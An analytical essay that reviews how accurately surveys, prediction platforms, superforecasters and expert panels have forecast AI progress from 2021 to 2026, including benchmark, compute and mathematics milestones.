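In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the statistical methods mattered. A gamma curve has only two parameters, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. One person thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a probability of 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly. The combined result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

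The method of averaging mattered much more. With the ordinary mean, a minority who give high probabilities raise the early part of the curve, and a minority who think automation will never come lower the later part. Under the original method, the combined forecast for full automation of labor doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski instead took the median probability for each year. This makes the combined forecast more confident, with later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. But he calls the mean a reasonable option and has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

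Adamczewski also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. The result is a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same survey can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which question is used and whether the two are merged. None of these dates represents a consensus. A quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

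The HLMI date has become much better known than the others. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level performance. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for occupations. Readers who learn about the survey from such articles will think that researchers expect faster change than their answers as a whole imply. If AI reaches human level in 2040, the HLMI forecast will have been slightly too late and the occupations forecast 76 years too late.

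### The people who didn't answer

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 survey did not take part. A reader replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that expert surveys in general may attract too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. They would presumably give earlier dates.

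Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the response rate is normal for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but its results imply a rate of only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. The invitation described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress, and the organisers offered $50 for a response after a trial showed that payment raised participation. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few left in protest at the questions.

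The organisers also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry, women and highly cited researchers were less likely to take part. Citation counts had no significant effect on when people expected HLMI, but region did. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. Correcting for their lower response rate would bring the combined date forward, but by a rough calculation the shift would be less than a year, much smaller than the effects of wording.

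Grace's defence is stronger on extinction risk, the subject of most of the criticism, than on dates. She shows that the median estimate of that risk is also 5% among people who have hardly thought about the subject, so committed worriers can't have produced it. The evidence on timing is less direct. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so enthusiasts probably didn't dominate the sample. The comparison with non-respondents covers their jobs, locations and careers, but not their opinions. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about 10% of those who didn't answer, though she thinks the true share is probably lower.

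## Prediction platforms: Metaculus and Hypermind

Researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys give their forecasts once, and nobody scores them. On a prediction platform, people can revise a forecast until the question closes, and the platform later scores it against the outcome. Most studies of platform forecasts about AI use data from Metaculus, a website with questions on topics as varied as new laws and the Riemann hypothesis. Hypermind, which pays prize money to accurate forecasters, hosted a contest on AI benchmarks that became well known for how badly the forecasters did.

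### How a platform combines forecasts

Metaculus's basic combined forecast for whether an event will happen, the Community Prediction, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight than old ones. If five equally weighted forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median is 30%, and it stays at 30% if the last forecaster switches to 99%. For questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus merges the forecasters' whole probability distributions into one.

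In a 2023 analysis of its AI forecasts, Metaculus described a second version, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people whose past forecasts were more accurate and then "extremises" the result by moving it away from 50%. If several people with different evidence each arrive at 70%, together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the combined forecast should be above 70%. One simple way to extremise is to square the odds. A probability of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9 when squared, or about 84%.

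Combining forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most people share. If nearly everyone expects too little progress, the median forecast will also be too low.

### The first studies of the Metaculus record

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) checked whether Metaculus forecasts leaned towards faster or slower AI progress. It covered the 64 AI questions that had resolved in a usable form by July 2021, and used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious.

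Forty-one of the questions asked whether a development would happen by a given date. The forecasts implied about 17.5 developments, but only 11 happened, a change ratio of 1.6. If the questions were independent, unbiased forecasts would miss by at least this much about 2.5% of the time. Dillon warned that the questions were probably not independent. By a rough formula, an average correlation of 0.1 between them would mean the 41 questions provide only about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

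This tendency did not show up in the Brier score. The forecasts scored 0.2027, and the expected score for perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities was 0.2032.

On the 16 questions with numerical answers, the forecasts showed no overall lean, with eight outcomes implying faster progress than forecast and eight implying slower. However, only two of the 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have fallen, so the forecasters were overconfident.

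The other seven were "when will this happen?" questions, and six of them had resolved early. Dillon also counted the 34 such questions on Metaculus that were still open, because the resolved ones alone would suggest status quo bias. Forecasters had given five of the 41 at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the count, and only two of those had. They had given another six a 25% to 75% chance, and two of those had resolved. So forecasters had, if anything, expected events too soon, although one of the open questions arguably should have resolved already.

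Dillon called the evidence for change bias weak, and some of it has little to do with AI. Some scores seem to have stayed low because nobody tried to raise them. In one case, researchers met the technical conditions but had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. Up to 40 overdue questions also remained unresolved because their author had still not settled them 18 months after promising to do so within weeks.

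Two analyses in early 2023 measured the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts, but not the direction of their errors. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, found an average Brier score of 0.230 for AI questions and 0.151 for all questions. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the AI forecasts looked little better than chance. Metaculus replied with a wider set of 64 yes-or-no AI questions, on which the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. It noted that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will do worse than 0.207 on questions where the true chance is between 30% and 70%. On 88 numerical questions, both predictions clearly beat a forecast that spreads its probability evenly.

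### Prieto's study of the AI progress tournament

The most informative study of the direction of bias came a few months later. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, commissioned a tournament of 111 questions about AI progress, with prizes for accuracy. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract for Hypermind to collaborate on the tournament. Hypermind ran the same questions, but the published analysis covers only Metaculus.

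By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applied the percentile test to the Metaculus Prediction at the moment each question closed. Prieto reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant more progress than forecasters expected.

The questions fell into four categories:

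- benchmark scores, mostly in image recognition and language
- compute, such as the performance of graphics chips per dollar or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers
- the number of new papers in fields such as computer vision
- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias. The percentiles were spread evenly enough that a standard statistical test could not distinguish them from those of an unbiased forecaster. The categories differed widely in the tournament data. An unbiased forecaster's average percentile would be close to 50.

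| Category | Resolved questions | Average percentile of the outcome | Outcomes in the highest tenth | Outcomes in the lowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 32 | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 0 | 2 |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | 0 | 6 |
| All questions | 69 | 44 | 8 | 14 |

Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and paper counts. Their slight overestimate of the economic indicators was not statistically significant. Pooling the categories hides these errors because the benchmark outcomes fill the top of the distribution and the others fill the bottom, so the pooled result depends on the mix of questions. If the organisers had asked twice as many questions about benchmarks and none about papers, the same forecasters would have appeared to have status quo bias.

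Many of the benchmark errors were small in absolute terms. In early 2021, forecasters expected the record on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs, to stay at about 57.4 until June. A new paper beat the record about a month after the question closed, and the question resolved at 58.7. The forecast missed by only about 1.3 points, but its range was so narrow that the outcome fell at the 97th percentile. Forecasters showed status quo bias and some overconfidence on several benchmarks. Their forecasts settled near the current record as months passed without a new one, but researchers then broke the record at roughly the same rate as in earlier years.

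Forecasters made the opposite mistake on paper counts, trusting the trend too much. They expected about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, as if exponential growth would continue, but researchers posted about 8,100. The largest compute error was in the forecast for graphics-chip performance per dollar in January 2022. It was almost three times the actual figure because supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners had driven up prices.

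The benchmark result also needs some adjustment. Three of the 32 outcomes count as the 0th percentile largely because of how the scale worked. For the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, the record did not change and was also the lowest answer the question allowed. Forecasters placed much of their probability for January 2022 close to that value, which was a good forecast but counts as a severe overestimate in the percentile test. Without these three questions, the benchmark average rises from 63 to 69.

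The underestimate also shrank over time. Leaving out the same three questions, the average percentile was 77 for benchmark questions due in June 2021, 73 for those due in January 2022 and 58 for those due in February 2023. One reason is that some records stopped improving. The best score on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, was 90.94 on all three dates, probably because researchers had lost interest in the benchmark. The median forecast rose from 90.7 for the first date, which was too low, to 91.9 for the last, which was too high.

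Prieto found that the difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though less clearly so for the economic indicators. These tests overstate the evidence if they treat every question as independent. The 32 benchmark questions cover only 13 benchmarks and indices, most of them at two or three dates, and the 17 paper questions cover six fields over overlapping periods. The difference is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

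### Whether the questions measured AI progress

The results are consistent with AI improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. Prieto offered this interpretation but doubted that the other categories measured AI progress well. Scientists mostly use the supercomputers on the TOP500 list for numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

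The study is good evidence that forecasters can err in opposite directions on different kinds of question, but much weaker evidence that they overestimate AI's effects on the economy. For example, a forecast of Alphabet's market value turned out 75% too high after the stock market slump of 2022, but that error has little to do with whether AI was useful.

The tournament forecasts were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus. Prieto measured them with a log score, where higher is better and zero is the score for spreading the probability evenly. They averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. The comparison is somewhat unfair because many tournament questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for Metaculus. Within the tournament, scores were no worse for forecasts made further ahead and no better for questions with more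 forecasters.

Other sets of questions show no clear bias, but they are small. Metaculus ran an earlier series in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found no bias in the 34 questions that had resolved, which were too few to divide by category. *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) examined 22 resolved questions in the same four categories as the later tournament and found generally decent accuracy and calibration.

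### The Hypermind contest on MATH and MMLU

Hypermind forecasters underestimated benchmark progress by far more. In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. He reviewed the first two rounds in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The benchmarks included MATH (competition mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level).

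| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by about 43, a change ratio of 0.13. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly bold. The forecasters expected too much progress on the altered images, which test a system's reliability more than its ability.

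The size of the MATH error depended heavily on a single day. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50%, and Google released the result on the day the forecasts came due. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, or about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to forecast the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster, reported in *Personal forecasting retrospective* that he came 70th of 146 in the 2022 contest, slightly above average, even though he missed badly on two questions, as the crowd did.

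The next round of forecasts was more accurate, at least on Metaculus. By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the outcomes fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar but slightly higher, and he judged them a little better than his own.

Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but missed again on MMLU, where the result was far outside their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, 5 points above the latest record, but the actual rise was 19 points. Steinhardt had publicly warned that this forecast looked too low, since combining two existing methods should already give about 74%. The questions stayed open for another month, so the forecasters had time to respond. One participant later suggested that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI,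 that the website had limited how wide a range they could give, and that showing them the current score may have lowered their forecasts.

Two benchmarks are too few to establish that Metaculus had overcome its earlier bias, but they show that two crowds can differ greatly on the same question at the same time. Hypermind's errors are therefore not a reliable guide to prediction platforms in general.

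### Evidence since 2023

No published analysis of platform forecasts about AI from 2024 to 2026 is as thorough as Prieto's. Research on forecasting platforms has increasingly focused on AI systems as forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews 11 analyses of what makes those systems more accurate. The best-known Metaculus questions about AI also remain open. In 2026, their median forecasts were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one.

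On most yes-or-no questions, "no" means that the status quo continued. Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, found that 34% of such questions on Metaculus had resolved "yes". In Dillon's smaller set of AI questions, the share was 27%.

The share of questions that resolved "yes" is even lower in a recent sample of 200 questions on all subjects. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a share of 15% for Metaculus, compared with 18% for the prediction market Manifold and 11% for Polymarket, another prediction market. Only 20 of the questions came from Metaculus, so its 15% is only three questions and is statistically compatible with the older figure of 34%. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* also suggests that "no" is the more common outcome on Manifold, since more markets had probabilities below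 10% than above 90% shortly before resolution.

A low share of "yes" answers does not mean that forecasters expected too much change, because they may have given low probabilities all along. But it does make a good Brier score easier to get. Someone who knew nothing about the subject and gave every question a 0% chance would score 0.34 on Grilo's questions, which is worse than answering 50% every time. On the 2026 sample, where 12% of all questions resolved "yes", the same person would score 0.12, slightly better than the 0.127 that the Metaculus community scored on its older questions.

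## Superforecasters and domain experts since 2022

The crowds on forecasting platforms mix people of every background, so we can't tell from their record whether forecasting skill or knowledge of AI matters more for accuracy. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, put the same questions to superforecasters and domain experts, and it has done so repeatedly since.

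### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some due within a few years and others not until 2100. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because it also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

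AI systems did better than most participants expected on three language benchmarks: MATH and MMLU, which Hypermind had also used, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

| Benchmark | Probability superforecasters gave to the actual result | Probability domain experts gave to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

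With a fourth question, on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the averages are 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

These figures seem to be the chances each group gave to a score at least as high as the real one. If so, in the percentile test the three benchmark results fall at about the 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles of the superforecasters' distribution, and the 79th, 75th and 57th of the experts'. The experts were nearly right about QuALITY. If the three benchmarks were independent, an unbiased forecaster would get percentiles as high as the superforecasters' about 4% of the time, and as high as the experts' about 28% of the time (by Fisher's method for combining probabilities). They are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. It points to status quo bias among the superforecasters, but these three questions alone show very little about the experts.

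The tournament's participants had more warning than Hypermind's first contestants, because Minerva's jump on MATH came at the end of June 2022 and the tournament continued for months afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the Hypermind contestants as superforecasters too. If that is right, two groups of superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH, one before the jump and one that had time to take it into account.

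Forecasts of what drives AI progress were also low. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares them with estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The median superforecaster expected spending on the largest training run to be $35 million in 2024, and the median expert expected $60 million. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Epoch estimated that spending grew by 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% and the experts' was 6% to 20%.

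The gap was similar for algorithms. Superforecasters expected them to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year and experts expected 1.4 to 1.7 times, while Epoch estimated 1.6 to 4.5 times. Some participants who gave low figures for spending argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that large companies were cutting costs. Epoch's estimates have wide ranges, so we can't tell from this comparison how large the errors were. But participants who expected training budgets to grow slowly and algorithms to improve slowly had a reason to expect slow gains in benchmark scores.

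### Why the same forecasters expected too much of hydrogen

Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

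These errors are consistent with each other, because someone who expects most technologies to improve at a moderate pace will underestimate progress in the fast ones and overestimate it in the slow ones. A single model release can also double a benchmark record, while cheap hydrogen needs equipment, cheap electricity and customers. This explanation is plausible but hardly tested, since there are only two climate results.

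On all three benchmarks and both climate questions, experts expected more change than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Even the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that is not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so XPT participants did have real skill. But the similar overall accuracy of superforecasters and experts is an average over several subjects, so it is little help in deciding which group to trust on AI.

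Individual participants also failed to beat two simple baselines over the 38 questions, a no-change forecast and a trend forecast. On carbon capture, the failure to beat the no-change forecast was due to change bias. The median superforecaster missed by 0.31 million tonnes, while a no-change forecast would have missed by at most 0.01 million tonnes unless capture had fallen since 2022. On MATH, however, forecasting any rise up to the real score would have beaten the no-change forecast.

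The total depends on the other questions too. Many of the 38 were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. If a forecaster gives each of ten rare events a 3% chance and none of them happens, the no-change forecast of 0% scores slightly better on all ten, even though 3% may have been sensible. Enough questions like these can outweigh a few on which the no-change forecast does badly.

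Much of the individuals' failure also seems to have come from random error. The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts raised accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they did not beat the trend forecast. If everyone had expected too much change on most questions, the median would have too.

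### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The institute had hoped short-run results would show whose long-run views deserve more trust. The two groups disagreed strongly about AI. Domain experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put the chance of any AI catastrophe by then at about 2%, even though that category also includes disasters most people would survive.

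The results didn't help settle the disagreement. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy, the most accurate quarter did not hold a distinctive view of the risks.

The accuracy scores cover every subject, so a participant could be wrong about the MATH benchmark and still reach the top quarter by being right about subjects such as hydrogen. Accuracy on the AI questions alone would be more relevant to AI risk, but a handful of closely linked questions could hardly support a reliable correlation.

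The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Two later studies in biology again found errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting knowledge. Most participants in both groups expected this to happen after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

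However, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people with practical work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which beginners attempted laboratory tasks using either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16%, and virologists were furthest off at 40%.

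Some of that error had nothing to do with AI, because forecasters also overestimated how well beginners would do without it. They expected 12% of the internet-only group to succeed, and 7% did. Of the 153 people in the trial, about four with AI and five without it succeeded. Those numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, though a success rate of 27% would have been hard to miss.

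### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the institute has run a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). More than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer a new set of questions roughly every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry.

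In the first three rounds, the forecasts of superforecasters and experts were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of comparisons. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. In drug discovery, however, superforecasters expected more progress, forecasting that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while experts forecast 25%. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons.

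The experts' forecasts varied little by profession. Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 8%, when chance would produce about 5%. This counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry are unusually hopeful, at least among those who joined the panel.

In an early result, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But it had asked experts what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. The 23% is therefore an expected vote share, not a probability. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario gives the same answer as one for whom 23% is only a best guess. The institute changed its wording after readers pointed this out.

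### Forecasts and outcomes so far

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several LEAP forecasts with events up to October 2026. Todd writes about AI and is a member of the panel.

| Quantity | Median or typical forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
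| Longest software task done with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The panel made its forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025, so AI passed the experts' figure for the end of 2026 within days of the survey's close. It also passed their figure of 33% for the end of 2030.

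Sources give two different scores for late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and Todd gives 53%. They can both be right, because the institute offered its figure as a minimum for the final result. The gap is also only three problems. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the hard set contained just 15, so 33% is five problems and 53% is eight.

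With only 15 problems, the exact size of the error means little, since five correct answers are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The same reader pointed out that when the survey began, the top four models had each solved one problem and together had solved three. GPT-5.2's five therefore look like a large advance over any single earlier model but a smaller one over the four combined. Even so, the best score rose by at least four problems in a few weeks, when the median expert had expected it to rise by about one in a year.

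The forecasts of time horizons came later and were still low. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes the figures LEAP uses. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' medians. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

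The question about work differs because it concerns deployment. Generative AI assisted about 4.1% of US work hours in November 2024, so a forecast of 4% for the end of 2025 effectively predicted no change. The share rose by more than a third. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue. These two results don't fit the pattern that the laboratory trial might suggest, in which people underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its practical use.

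They also don't show that LEAP's forecasts are too low in general. The forecast dates for three of the four quantities in the table had not yet arrived when Todd wrote. A record score can only rise, so an early check can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high, as he acknowledges. LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro were certainly too low, but most of the panel's questions are still open.

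### Revisions in 2026

In spring 2026 the panel again answered one of its first questions, which was how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

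Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The public's average hardly moved. These shifts are modest, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. Another 15% moved up by more than one level, and 11% moved down by more than one. The two surveys were nine months apart and provide only one revision per person.

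Superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts on some questions. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Their median date for AGI is 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. LEAP defines AGI by performance across non-physical occupations and requires a majority of the panel to agree that it exists. Both AGI dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which each group thinks is 80% likely. When the other 20% is included, the experts' forecasts imply a 50% chance of AGI by roughly 2057.

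The three-year difference on AGI is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since they give a 25% chance to dates before 2039 and another 25% to dates after 2065. The two-year difference on eight-hour tasks is more striking, because as recently as December 2025 experts usually expected more progress than superforecasters when the two groups disagreed.

Even the superforecasters' new dates imply a slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.5 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, but going from 3.5 hours to eight by the end of 2028 means doubling about every 20 months, and the experts' figures imply more than three years per doubling. Group medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, but the difference is too large for rounding to explain. Forecasters seem to have accepted the recent pace for the next few months and expected progress to slow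 soon afterwards.

Superforecasters have also become more worried than experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports that superforecasters gave such an event a median chance of 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The 2022 question was about extinction, which is far more severe, so this result doesn't show that superforecasters have changed their minds about extinction.

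Some forecasters have had to revise their view of AI's forecasting ability. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He had suspected that they were unsuited to the task. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, thinks they are close to the best human performance.

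## Mathematics: one field, every kind of forecaster

AI researchers, superforecasters, economists, traders, mathematicians and an AI model have made predictions about AI and mathematics, and progress outpaced most of those predictions within 16 months. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By September 2026 they had solved almost all of FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. That month an AI system settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids. In November a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

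### Olympiad gold

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast the year in which AI would first win Olympiad gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% chance, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. If these are the chances of gold by 2025, the result falls at about the 2nd percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 9th percentile of the experts'. A low percentile means the event came earlier than expected, which suggests status quo bias. The superforecasters' miss is hard to attribute to bad luck, but an unbiased forecaster would see a result at or below the experts' percentile on about one question in twelve.

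Mathematicians were surprised too, even though they were watching much closer to the event. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes them as shocked that the programs had become so good so quickly. At least one prominent forecast, Olympiad gold by 2025, had the year right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, lists that forecast as the only success among the five it has settled.

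### FrontierMath

When the LEAP panel began in mid-2025, the best score on FrontierMath was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. The best score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

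The experts had forecast a rise of 56 points over more than five years, but AI gained 75 points in just over a year. Since the record score can't fall, the change ratio for 2030 will be at most 0.75 for the experts and 0.41 for the public. Those ratios understate the error because scores can't exceed 100%.

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. AI passed his 2026 figure a year early. He gives two reasons for the miss. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points instead of ratios, so he didn't treat a rise from 10% to 20% as the same size of step as one from 2% to 4%.

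Correcting that second mistake would have raised the trend forecast, but it would still have been too low. Between mid-2025 and the end of the year, the odds of success on a FrontierMath problem roughly tripled. Extending that trend gives a score of about 75% to 80% for September 2026.

Forecasters could still expect too much. The Metaculus question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved "no", so anyone who expected that score by the end of 2025 was too early by some months.

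### The open problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Until 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. AI models resolved other long-standing problems first. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry, and in July an AI model settled the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that mathematicians had verified the July result by the next morning.

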